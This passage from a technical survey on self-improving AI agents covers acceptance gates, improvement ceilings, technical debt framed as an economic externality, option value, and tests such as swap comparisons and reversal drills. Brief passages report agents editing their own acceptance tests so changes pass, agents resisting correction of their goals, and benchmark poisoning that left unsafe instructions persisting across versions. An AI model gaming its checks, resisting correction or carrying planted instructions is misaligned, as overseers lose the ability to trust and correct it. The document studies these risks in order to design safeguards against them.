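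The theory also counts the examples needed for learning, but not the labour or computing. It treats two versions of a program that always give the same answers as the same rule, so the two-gate rule cannot detect technical debt that leaves the answers unchanged. Finally, the theory assumes that training finds the best-fitting rule the system's design allows, but networks that have lost plasticity can fail to find it.

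### Improvement from a fixed set of changes

A cap on capacity may protect learning, but it also limits how good the system can become. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, studied what happens when the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed. Let $B$ be the highest quality available within that set, $V_0$ the quality at the start, and $\eta_t$ the average gain in round $t$. Since the gains cannot add up to more than the room available,

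$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V_0.$$

An agent that starts at 60 with a ceiling of 90 can gain a point or more in at most 30 rounds. If the rounds continue, the gains must shrink towards zero. An agent that gained at least a point in every round would eventually pass any ceiling, which is possible only if the reachable set keeps growing. But a growing set does not guarantee such gains, because an agent could keep adding tools that each help less than the one before.

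This simple result does not predict how soon progress slows. Endless gains also require a measure of quality with no maximum. An agent cannot solve more than 100% of the tasks in a benchmark, so its score will level off even if the reachable set is still growing.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that agents' performance levelled off as they revised their solutions to 55 programming tasks over four rounds. Claude Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 15.6 percentage points to 6.8 and then 2.9. But solved tasks could not add further gains, and the remaining tasks were harder. In real AI-assisted programming sessions, the amount of code changed usually fell from one commit to the next. The same happened in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools, so the decline may be a normal part of editing.

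Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that the reachable set can grow while the model stays the same, up to a final ceiling set by the model. For example, an agent might write a script for testing code in isolation and keep it, so that in later rounds it could attempt changes it previously couldn't check. They propose an experiment that would hold the model fixed and vary only the scaffold, but they have not run it.

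*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) reports results that fit this assumption. A fixed model rewrote its own scaffold for playing text-based games. Its progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in BabyAI and 33.0 in Crafter, but it did not improve in the much harder NetHack. Zhou attributes the failure in NetHack to both the model's limited ability and a lack of useful feedback, so the result does not isolate the model's ceiling as the cause.

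A different fixed limit matters little in practice. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, shows that an agent cannot rewrite itself to solve problems that no program with the same resources could solve. This result does not rule out anything that such a program could compute in unlimited time, and Lu notes that it does not limit the rate of improvement.

### A cap that protects learning also rules out designs

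In the polynomial example, the cap can limit later improvement. Suppose the correct rule divides the range from −1 to 1 into 13 equal stretches with alternating labels, so it changes sign 12 times. If the data are spread evenly over the range, an agent capped at degree 10 must get at least one whole stretch wrong. Its error stays at or above 1/13, or 7.7%, however much data it collects.

Raising the cap to degree 11 doesn't help, because the polynomial still has one sign change too few, but degree 12 removes the error entirely. A test that judges one degree at a time would reject degree 11 and never reach degree 12, which is a small case of lock-in. The two-gate rule would normally reject degree 12 even if the agent proposed it directly and the cap allowed it. With 10,000 examples and a capacity of 13, the rule requires a gain of about 9 points, and only 7.7 are available.

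More data can ease the conflict. Wang, Dorchen and Jin allow the cap to rise as the number of training examples grows, but the validation set must grow too. Raising the capacity from 11 to 101 while keeping $\varepsilon_V$ at 0.037 requires about 74,000 validation examples instead of 10,000. The reachable set can keep growing, but only as fast as the agent gets new data. The designers must either choose the new cap before looking at the validation results, use fresh examples, or use special safeguards for reusing old ones.

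The guarantee also depends on nobody weakening the agent's acceptance test. An agent that can edit this test may lower the margin or raise the cap so that more of its changes pass. Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore require that the test stay fixed, or that every change to it preserve the cap on the reachable set. A second test could enforce this, but it would need protection too, and they leave that problem unsolved.

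Designers can stop the regress by keeping one layer that the agent cannot change. In Zhou's system, the agent can rewrite its scaffold and its strategy for making such rewrites. It cannot change the evaluation signals, the split between training and test tasks, or the code that runs the strategy rewrites. Lu's guarantee for an agent that learns from a teacher also relies on a check the agent cannot change, although the agent may revise how it chooses its questions.

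A protected gate can still make mistakes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every true improvement and reject everything else. For any such gate, there is a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves a related result for gates that classify changes to model weights as safe or unsafe. For a wide range of risk limits, such a gate either lets unsafe changes accumulate or accepts ever fewer improvements.

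Time limits prevent the self-referring program from working, because it cannot finish running the gate before its own time is up. They can also let losses build up unnoticed. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for the benchmark, so it scores 0. Each change makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five changes, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can solve only five of the original ten tasks. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

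When such a check exposes a flaw in the gate, people need to be able to correct the flaw. An agent that meets both of Everitt and colleagues' conditions could make this difficult. They point out that such an agent judges any new utility function by the one it already has, so it will resist changes even when the designers got the original wrong.

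## Costs passed to later systems: the comparison with economics

A factory that dumps waste into a lake saves money on disposal, but the people who fish there catch less. Economists call such a side effect an externality. AIER's *What, Exactly, Are Negative Externalities?* quotes the economist George Stigler's definition, an effect on "a person who was not a party to the decision". The factory's owner doesn't pay for the damage, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner did. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, adds that the effect can be good. A company's research helps other companies, which pay nothing for it, so companies do less research than would be best overall.

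A decision creates an intertemporal externality when it imposes a cost on later people who have no say in it. John et al. (1997) point out that only living policymakers control an economy's resources, although their decisions also affect later generations.

A self-modification with a future cost looks similar, because later versions inherit the extra work.

### Who gains from a change and who pays

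In the database example, the improver proposes copying the field names into forty tools, and the acceptance test approves the change under a rule the designers chose. The company gets working tools a little sooner, but a later version has to make extra edits. The software has no money to lose, but the company pays for the extra computing, staff review the edits and users wait longer.

Several writers have made parts of this comparison. Allan Kelly has long thought that much technical debt could count as an externality, because it pushes costs onto someone else. *The Data Hydration Gap* (2026) applies the idea to the architecture of company data systems. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that AI companies may harm future generations, who cannot penalise them. No established work seems to have applied the idea to a system that modifies itself, so the comparison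 is only an analogy, and some parts of it hold better than others.

A self-modification also determines which later versions will exist, which complicates comparing outcomes. Broome's *Efficiency and future generations* examines the same problem in climate policy, where some of the people who live with a policy's results would never have been born under a different policy. The usual ways of comparing outcomes fail in such cases because they depend on which outcome the same people would prefer. This matters less for the coding agent, because the company and most of its users will exist either way and can compare the two outcomes.

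Changes can also help later versions. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how progress in AI affects further progress. They roughly estimate that, since the launch of coding agents, each one-unit rise in model capability has increased the productivity of AI research by about 9%. But past progress can make new improvements harder to find, whatever the condition of the code. The model represents algorithmic progress by a single number, so it cannot distinguish a tidy change from an untidy one that gives the same gain.

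### The value of keeping a choice open

A change that rules out a later option has a cost even if nobody yet knows whether that option would have been any good. Economists worked out how to value such options in the 1970s. The main papers were Arrow and Fisher's "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year. In the basic problem, someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land now, given that development can be delayed but not undone.

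The coding agent faces the same problem if moving to a database means permanently deleting its old text notes. Suppose the database is worth 10 now and 10 later. Keeping the text notes is worth only 6 now, but it lets the agent later use a new search method that needs the full text. That method has a one-half chance of being worth 24 later and is otherwise worth nothing. If it fails, the agent can still move to the database later and get 10.

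| What the evaluation counts | Adopt the database now | Keep the text notes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present results only | 10 | 6 | Adopt |
| Both periods, with the plan fixed now | 20 | 18 | Adopt |
| Both periods, with the later choice made after learning | 20 | 23 | Keep |

In the second row, the agent must decide today what it will do later. The new method is worth 12 on average, which is better than 10, so the agent plans to keep the notes and use the method, for a total of 18. In the third row, the agent waits to see whether the method works. It then gets 24 or 10, for an average of 17, which brings the total to 23.

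The option value is the difference between 23 and 18. If $M$ is the later value of the method,

$$E[\max(M, 10)] - \max(E[M], 10) = 17 - 12 = 5.$$

It can never be negative, because an agent that learns something can always ignore it and follow the original plan.

This is the definition in Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. OECD's *Quasi-option value* instead compares waiting with the best plan fixed now. Here that plan is to adopt, so the answer is 23 − 20 = 3. Learning is worth 5 to someone who keeps the notes, and the net advantage of keeping them is 3. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how the two kinds of value are related.

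If the method works with probability $p$, keeping the notes is worth

$$6 + 24p + 10(1-p) = 16 + 14p.$$

This is more than 20 only if $p$ is above 4/14, or about 0.29. Below that, the agent should adopt the database now, even though doing so rules out the new method. If the plan is fixed now, keeping the notes is better only when $6 + 24p$ is above 20, which means $p$ is above about 0.58. Between 0.29 and 0.58, a forecast with correct numbers can still lead to the wrong choice, because it leaves out what the agent will learn.

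### When waiting is the mistake

If the agent waits, it gets 4 fewer points now, since the text notes are worth 6 and the database 10. Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent will learn something useful in the meantime. If nobody is going to test the new method, the comparison goes back to 18 against 20, and the agent should adopt the database.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where acting early may permanently waste money, but waiting allows irreversible warming. In a self-improving system, a delayed security fix may let an attacker steal data, and no later version can undo the theft.

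A small trial is sometimes better than either adopting or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding when to adopt AI. A company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation, whereas a company that runs a small trial keeps its options open and learns this too. If the coding agent could run a trial that showed immediately whether the new method works, the agent would get 30 if the method works and 20 if it doesn't, or 25 on average. The trial is therefore better than waiting if running it lowers this average by less than 2.

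The case for waiting also depends on how hard the change is to undo. Suppose the agent could adopt the database now and recover the full notes later at a cost of $c$. It would do this only if the method worked, so adopting now would be worth

$$10 + \tfrac{1}{2}(24 - c) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = 27 - \tfrac{c}{2}.$$

This is better than waiting if $c$ is below 8. The large rewrites at Bun and GitHub suggest that $c$ is often low for code, but it may be much higher for lost data or a model's weights. If $c$ is above 14, going back is not worth it, so the change is irreversible in practice.

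According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the general economic case for flexibility holds more widely than people had recognised, but it can fail when decision-makers are very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

Few studies have measured how large option values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more came to over 75% of what they would pay on average. There seem to be no estimates for self-modifying AI systems.

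### When the same owner pays later

Owners often have a reason to protect the future value of what they own. *Why governments can't be trusted to protect the long run* gives the example of a farmer who will retire in a few seasons and wants to sell the land. Overworking the soil would increase the last few harvests and leave the damage to the next owner. But buyers will pay less for poor soil, so the farmer looks after it.

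Broome shows how this can work across many generations. A forester chooses between planting oaks and redwoods, which nobody will cut down for centuries. The forester will sell to someone who will sell to someone else, and each price depends on what the buyer expects the next buyer to pay. Future demand for timber can therefore affect what the forester plants today, but only through people's guesses about it.

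A company that keeps its self-improving system also owns the later versions and will pay for the extra edits, so an acceptance test that ignores those edits mostly harms the company's own future. Economists use the term "internalities" for harms that people impose on their future selves (Whitman, 2006). The usual examples are problems of self-control, such as consuming too much of something harmful. The example of the coding agent's field names is closer to these problems than to the factory's waste.

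Because of this difference, the company has its own reason to solve the problem. It would gain from adding future costs to its acceptance test, so nobody outside needs to force it to, whereas the factory's owner would lose money by cleaning up the lake.

Even so, the people who make decisions in a company may not have to deal with the results. Communications of the ACM's *Managing Technical Debt* points out that developers earn more credit for speed than for maintainable code, and may have left before the problems appear. Many companies also pass finished software to a separate maintenance team. An improvement loop has a similar weakness if it scores each change only once, when the change is made, because later trouble never affects that score.

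Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, measured a shift of this kind among people. After GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, they compared Microsoft's open-source projects in languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. Less active contributors submitted more code, and submissions needed 2.4% more revision. The projects' core contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Copilot was a very early tool then, and the study is better evidence that AI can move work between people than that AI-written code stays hard to change for years.

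A cost can also move between teams that share an owner. *The Data Hydration Gap* finds that when teams design their data separately, architectural debt grows with the square of the number of teams. One possible reason is that teams with different formats need a converter for each pair that exchanges data, so five teams need up to 10 converters and ten teams need up to 45. Each team saves the effort of agreeing on a format, and the company pays for the converters.

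Competition can make a company ignore costs that it fully understands. Suppose two companies each choose between the database and the text notes, and one that adopts now takes customers worth 4 from a rival that waits. If both wait, each can expect 23. If only one adopts, it gets 24 and the other gets 19. If both adopt, each gets 20. Adopting is better for each company whatever the other does, so both adopt and get 20, although they would prefer 23. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) finds a similar arms race in its model of AI use, where everyone would prefer less use overall but nobody wants to fall behind.

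Finally, a change may harm people unconnected with the company. When agents' saved strategies made them more willing to write harmful code, the possible victims included people who had never used the agents. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other costs that AI companies do not fully bear, including environmental damage and the time users spend checking false answers. These are externalities in the ordinary sense, and owning the later system gives a company little reason to prevent them.

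### How much weight later costs should get

Economists usually discount future costs, which means giving them less weight the later they come. At 1% a year, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $370,000 today, and at 5% as about $7,600. The choice of rate can therefore decide whether a climate policy looks worthwhile. CORE Econ's *Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth* notes that economists disagree about how to discount costs to future generations.

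This disagreement matters much less for costs that arrive within months. Even at a discount rate of 5% a year, a cost six months away keeps about 98% of its weight. The chance that someone will replace the system first usually matters more. If that chance is 10% each month, the system has a 53% chance of still being in use after six months.

In the database example, let $\gamma$ be the weight given to later results. Adopting now is worth $10 + 10\gamma$ and waiting is worth $6 + 17\gamma$, so waiting is better only if $\gamma$ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. With a 10% monthly chance of replacement, the agent should wait if the later period is five months away, but not if it is six.

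Technical debt can be a sensible choice for the same reason. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, consider a team building an experimental product that it may abandon. The team can build it properly at cost $C_r$ or take shortcuts at a lower cost $C_s$. With probability $p$ the product succeeds, and the team must then spend $D$ on repairing the shortcuts. If it fails, the properly built version leaves parts worth $\Delta\Pi$ more for the next project. With $\delta$ as the weight on later results, the shortcuts are worth taking if

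$$C_r - C_s > \delta\big[pD + (1-p)\Delta\Pi\big].$$

Suppose that copying the field names saves the coding agent 4 hours now, but there is a 30% chance that the database will stay in use, in which case cleaning up the copies will take 10 hours. If future hours count as much as present ones and the tidy version would not help with a replacement database, copying adds an expected 3 hours of later work, so the agent should copy the names. If the tidy version would also save 2 hours of work on a replacement database, the expected later work rises to 4.4 hours, and the agent should not copy them.

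Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari offer a theory without data and name exceptions to it. A security hole can cause harm whether or not the product succeeds. Removing a shortcut can also take more work as other parts come to depend on it. If the cleanup in the example grew to 20 hours, the expected cleanup time would be at least 6 hours.

Planners can also easily misjudge when a system will be replaced. In 2011, the University of California, Berkeley, decided not to spend a million dollars upgrading an email system that it planned to use for only 12 more months. Disks failed during a period of heavy use, and the system went down. Communications of the ACM describes this as a deliberate bet that turned out badly but could have saved the money. Infrastructure can outlast the model that created it. A company may replace its coding model every few months and keep the same database for years, so the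 discount should be based on the database's expected life, not the model's.

### Charges, bonds and precaution

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging polluters for the harm they do to others. An acceptance test could similarly subtract the expected reduction in later results from a change's score. In the database example, adopting the database now reduces the average later result from 17 to 10, so the charge would be 7. The database would then score 3 and the text notes 6, so the test would keep the notes. In general, the charge is $14p$, which gives the right choice for every value of $p$.

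Broome explains that a charge can correct an externality even if the money never reaches the people harmed. A penalty in an acceptance test can therefore work even though subtracting points from a score doesn't compensate anyone. Pigou also proposed subsidies for activities that benefit others. A test could give extra points to a change that helps later versions. Design Y started 2 points behind design X, so a bonus of slightly more than 2 points would have been enough to select Y.

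The right charge is hard to set. In the example, the designers need to know what the new method might be worth and how likely it is to work. In the earlier model of shortcuts, a change that brings real improvement $s$ and a gain from shortcuts $c$ has a total value of $s + c - 2c = s - c$. A charge of 2 for each shortcut point would make the test score equal this value, but the designers can't calculate the charge from the test alone because it records only the sum of $s$ and $c$.

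Charging for something easier to measure could do harm. Erosion, for example, was almost uncorrelated with whether an agent passed the next checkpoint, so a charge on it might lead agents to spend effort splitting up functions without making later work more successful.

Bargaining can sometimes replace a charge. According to Helbling, Ronald Coase's argument for bargaining requires conditions such as clear property rights, low bargaining costs and no uncertainty or hidden information. Later versions of a system can't take part in today's negotiations, but a maintenance team can. A company could let that team refuse a change unless the team proposing it paid for the expected upkeep. The two teams would still have to agree on how much upkeep to expect.

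A bond puts off much of this calculation, because nobody has to estimate the chance of trouble in advance. In many places, a mining company has to deposit money before it digs, and gets it back after restoring the land. Similarly, a team that wanted to change a shared interface could set aside part of its computing budget, and get it back if the change caused no trouble within six months. The team's company would still need to know how large the damage could be, how long to hold the deposit and which change had caused a given problem. In the scheduling program that an agent adapted for Python 3, a bond that ended after the next change would have returned the whole deposit, because the missing definitions caused no failures until later code needed them.

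A different approach is precaution, which means requiring stronger evidence before making a change that nobody can undo. Designers then need to recognise irreversible changes and judge whether they will learn anything by waiting. In the database example, always waiting would be wrong whenever the method's chance of success was below 0.29. At 0.2, for instance, waiting is worth 18.8 and adopting now is worth 20.

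It may be cheaper to make the change easier to undo. If the agent stores the old notes and writes a converter, going back might cost only 2. Adopting the database now would then be worth 26, compared with 23 for waiting, so it would be worth spending up to 3 on the storage and the converter. The agent must be able to store everything the change would destroy, but it doesn't need an exact probability that the new method will work.

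## Tests that could measure future costs

Charges, bonds and stricter evidence for irreversible changes all require at least a rough estimate of their future costs. A score on present tasks can't provide one, but several other tests might. Researchers have run some on self-improving agents and others only on toy problems, and a few seem to be untried.

### Running the next round from both versions

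A successor test starts with two copies of the system, one from just before a change and one from just after it. Each copy gets the same budget for further improvement. The designers then compare the best version from each side on tasks that played no part in either search. If the new version leads by $D_0$ points today and by $D_k$ points after $k$ more rounds, the change's future cost over that period is

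$$F_k = D_0 - D_k.$$

Design X, for example, led design Y by 2 points at the start but trailed by 8 once each had ten parts. Choosing X therefore had a future cost of 10 points. A negative $F_k$ means the change made later improvement easier.

The designers should also count how many different successful changes each side found, because a side that relied on one lucky discovery may have less left to build on. But noise easily inflates such counts. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, consider a system that tries 99 changes, none of them an improvement, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. If scores differ only by chance, the $n$th version to take the test has a 1-in-$n$ chance of setting a new record, so the system keeps

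$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

changes on average. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², which rewrites the code of an AI research agent. Its three complete runs kept seven, two and four changes, so noise alone could have produced those counts. The better evidence of progress is that the final agent from the main run also beat the starting agent on four benchmarks that had no role in choosing the changes.

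A successor test also mixes two effects, because a self-modifying coding agent both makes the changes and is the code it changes. Designers could have the old and new versions each work on both the old and the new code, and record the points each pairing gains in one round.

| Version that makes the changes | Starting from the old code | Starting from the new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6 | 3 |
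| New version | 8 | 5 |

In these invented figures, the change made the agent 2 points better at improving code but made the code 3 points harder to improve. Testing each version only on its own code combines the two effects. The new version gains 5 points and the old version gains 6, so the change looks slightly harmful. Designers who can see both effects could try to keep the better agent and tidy up the code.

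Ordinary runs test each state of the code only with its own improver. Chen and colleagues prove that, under this condition, no number of further runs can separate the effect of the improver from the effect of the code it starts with. They propose a swap test that gives the old and new improvers the same starting system and the same budget. They examined 90 studies of systems described by their creators as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four had run this comparison.

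*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest results, from a test in which the original improver worked on one copy of an improved system and an updated improver worked on another. The original added an average of 4.9 points across four benchmarks, and the updated one added 7.2. After five rounds, including the shared first round, the total gains were 20.7 and 26.2 points. Gains per round shrank to 0.7 points with the original improver and 1.4 with the updates. Liu and colleagues point out that the equal budgets don't include the resources used to update the improver, so the advantage may not have justified them.

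Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar comparison without a clear result. They used either an agent that AIDE² had discovered or a strong human-designed agent to improve the same starting agent. Each had three runs of 50 steps, and the average scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The discovered agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs are too few to establish that it was faster. At the pace of the main run, which produced 100 versions in eight days, the six runs would total about 24 days of running time. Srikanth and colleagues considered a decisive comparison prohibitively expensive.

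Neither team varied the starting code, so their tests would not have detected whether a better improver left worse code behind. Test results can also change with the model. Chen and colleagues note that in tests of STOP, a program that improves its own improvement code, the improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A company that replaces its model every few months may have to repeat the test.

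Designers must also decide what experience each improver gets. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes tests that give both improvers the same data from tests in which each collects its own. Shared data makes the comparison cleaner, but it would hide the harm from a database that fails to record something useful. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) outlines a test of the next round of improvement, in which the updated improver revises itself twice from the same starting point, once with its new experience and once with its earlier knowledge frozen. Comparing what the two revisions can teach fresh learners would show whether the new experience led to a better next improver.

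### Giving two designs the same later work

To find out whether the database makes later work harder, the designers can copy a project just before the infrastructure change, put the database in one copy and leave the text file in the other. The same agent then carries out the same later requests on both, so only the code differs. Pan and colleagues used paired histories this way for small edits.

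Both copies must pass the same tests before the later requests begin. Otherwise, ordinary errors could be mistaken for technical debt. If one copy fails, the designers should have it repaired, because dropping such pairs would leave mostly easy projects.

The later requests also need to involve the infrastructure. A new feature that never touches stored notes would not test the database, so the designers might ask the agent to rename a field, combine notes from two teams or search the full text. They could repeat these requests after 0, 10 and 20 more tools have been added to see whether the extra work grows, as it would if each new tool had its own copy of the field names.

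Trivedi and Schmitt's comparison of clean and messy code took 660 trials. Repeating it at three stages would take 1,980 trials, plus the work of building the extra tools. This is feasible for short tasks, but the design doesn't measure changes to the agent's own skill. Nobody seems to have used it for infrastructure changes, where it would probably be most informative.

### Requirements that arrive after the design

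Test designers can also hold back some requirements until the system has chosen a design. They might ask an agent to build a tool that stores notes, wait until the agent has added several features, and then require it to delete everything about one person. An agent that spread each person's details across forty files will have more work to do than one that kept them together.

Later requirements may also be harder in themselves, so the test needs a comparison run in which the agent knows all of them from the start. If agents complete the final request 80% of the time with advance notice and 65% without it, the lack of notice lowers their success rate by 15 percentage points. An agent whose success rate falls by only 5 points is better at choosing designs that can adapt. This test measures an agent's general design habits better than it measures the later effects of one particular change.

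SlopCodeBench already presents its requirements in stages. Liu and colleagues also list newer benchmarks for changing conditions. EvoPathBench tests what agents retain when rules change, and ServeLearnBench hides the rule changes, so agents have to adapt from results. They warn that fresh tasks alone are not enough, because an agent may still succeed by using shortcuts that fit the old testing procedure. Hidden requirements therefore have to be of a new kind.

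Writing realistic requirements and replacing them once agents have seen them would take the most work. The test could also reward too much caution. An agent might add settings and layers for needs that never arise, so the score should include the work it did before the new requirement arrived.

### Undoing a change on purpose

A reversal drill tests whether a self-modification can be undone and how much work that takes. Companies sometimes practise restoring backups for a similar reason, since a backup may turn out to be useless when they need it. The designers copy the system, choose a change that later work has built on, and have an agent remove it from the copy while keeping everything else working. They record the computing and staff time, the number of files edited, the tests that fail and any data the agent cannot recover.

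One drill measures how long removal takes at a single moment. Repeating the drill after 5, 10 and 20 further changes would show how quickly that time grows and provide data for checking the $n/i$ model. If removing the database takes one hour after 5 later changes and four hours after 20, the time is growing roughly in proportion to the number of later changes, which is a reason to decide soon whether to keep the database.

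A drill may also show that a change has no effect. The final AIDE² agent contained a rule to stop it from choosing solutions that had scored well once by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over the agent's test runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent selected. It was also unclear to them which other parts mattered and which were left over from earlier changes.

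Even a successful removal may leave effects behind. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which an agent turned contaminated experiences into reusable skills, which continued to affect later tasks after the researchers deleted the original experiences. In another case, a poisoned benchmark led coding agents to keep unsafe instructions in later versions, even though those versions improved themselves on clean benchmarks. A drill should therefore run the repaired system for a few more rounds and check whether the old behaviour returns.

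The drill takes about as much work as a real reversal, but it can run on a copy of the system without disturbing users. Because the copy includes only the system itself, the drill misses outside programs and people's habits. There seem to be no published drills of this kind on a self-improving agent.

### Penalties for lost options

The tests described so far measure what happens after a change. Another approach can estimate in advance which future tasks a change would make harder, and penalize the change for it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes such a penalty for agents that learn from rewards. An agent that breaks a vase while carrying a box can't put flowers in the vase later, so it loses the reward for that possible task.

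At the end of the current task, the agent is in some state $s$ and receives an extra reward of

$$\beta \sum_i F(i)\, E\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the task would take from $s$. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes longer tasks worth less, and an impossible task is worth nothing. The parameter $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks relative to the present one.

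This reward can encourage an agent to interfere with other people. If someone is about to eat some food, the agent can keep more future tasks possible by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's state with a baseline state $s'$, which is what would have happened if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. When outcomes are certain, each task is then worth

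$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))},$$

so the agent gets no extra credit for making a task easier than it would have been by default. This gives the same incentives as a penalty that counts only losses.

Turner and colleagues (2020) proposed a related method called attainable utility preservation. In a simple form, the agent's reward for action $a$ becomes

$$r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

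where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could later do on goal $i$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Because of the absolute value, the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. This can discourage an agent from acquiring power it doesn't need, but a self-improving system is supposed to gain abilities.

The coding agent's database shows the difference. Suppose two future tasks are equally likely: a full-text search and a table of statistics. The search takes 2 steps with the text notes and 4 with a database and a stored copy of the notes, but it is impossible if the agent deletes the notes. The table takes 10 steps with the text notes and 1 with the database. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the results are as follows.

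| Choice | Average value of future tasks | Penalty for losses only | Penalty for all differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the text notes | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt the database and delete the notes | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Adopt the database and store a copy of the notes | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Storing a copy removes most of the penalty for losses. The attainable-utility penalty stays large because it also counts gains, and the database makes statistics much easier, which is why the agent might choose it. An acceptance test for a self-improving system should therefore count only losses, unless its designers also want to limit how powerful the system becomes.

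A simpler rule would reward an agent for being able to return to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this rule treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire as equally bad, since neither is reversible. If the task is to make an omelette, the agent has to break eggs, and the rule then gives it no reason to avoid the fire. For the coding agent, deleting one obsolete log would count as much as deleting every note.

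The penalty also depends on the choice of baseline. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the penalty compares each step with doing nothing from that point, the broken vase is the default outcome once the door is open, so the agent gets no credit for closing it. A comparison with the original situation still counts the broken vase as a loss. Similarly, an acceptance test that compares each version only with its parent may fail to count an option that an earlier version lost.

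Krakovna and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds. It avoided both side effects and interference when it used a baseline, while the reversibility reward failed when the task required an irreversible action. Applying the method to a real coding agent would be much harder, because someone has to list the future tasks and estimate how much work each would take. The calculation then takes little compute, but its result can be no more accurate than those estimates.

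### Judging changes by what happened afterwards

Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which dates from the 1990s, needs no forecast. The system keeps enough information to undo each change and occasionally checks whether rewards have come in faster since that change. Let $R(t)$ be the total reward by time $t$, and let $v_1 < v_2 < \cdots < v_k$ be the times of the changes still in force. The system keeps them all only if

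$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \cdots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}.$$

Otherwise, it undoes the most recent change and checks again.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day for 100 days and then makes change A. It earns 1.5 points a day for the next 100 days, makes change B, and earns 1.4 points a day for another 100. On day 300, it has averaged 1.30 points a day over its whole life, 1.45 since A and 1.40 since B. The average since B is lower than the average since A, so the agent undoes B and keeps A.

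The method can detect a cost that appears long after the acceptance test, but detection may take a long time. If, after day 300, a delayed fault in A lowers the agent's reward to 0.8 points per day, A's early success keeps the average above the old rate for another 450 days. The algorithm removes the newest changes first, so the agent must undo every change made since A before it can undo A.

The algorithm compares the system with its own past, not with what would have happened under another design. It would therefore keep design X, whose score rises with every added part, even though Y's score would have risen faster. If tasks become unusually hard or easy after a change, the algorithm may also wrongly attribute the resulting fall or rise in rewards to that change. Schmidhuber and colleagues tested it on small simulated problems such as mazes. It takes little extra computing because it uses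 rewards the system already collects, but a harmful change continues to do damage until there is enough evidence against it.

### How many runs the tests need

Suppose agents complete a later request 55% of the time from the old version and 50% from the new one. The usual formula for the number of independent runs on each side is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

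where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one of this size.

| Success rate falls from 55% to | Independent runs on each side |
|---|---|
| 54% | about 39,000 |
| 50% | about 1,560 |
| 45% | about 390 |
| 40% | about 170 |

Detecting a fall to 50% therefore takes about 3,120 runs in total. Ten attempts at the same request give less information than ten different requests, so the designers can't reach this number just by repeating a small benchmark. If both versions attempt the same requests and get different results on 20% of them, about 630 pairs, or 1,260 runs, are enough.

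Comparing scores takes fewer runs than comparing pass/fail results when scores vary little between runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's repeated Polyglot runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that spread, detecting a 5-point difference would take about five full runs in each group, and detecting a 2-point difference would take a little over 20. If SWE-bench results vary as much, detecting a 2-point difference there would take more than 40 runs in total, each lasting about two weeks.

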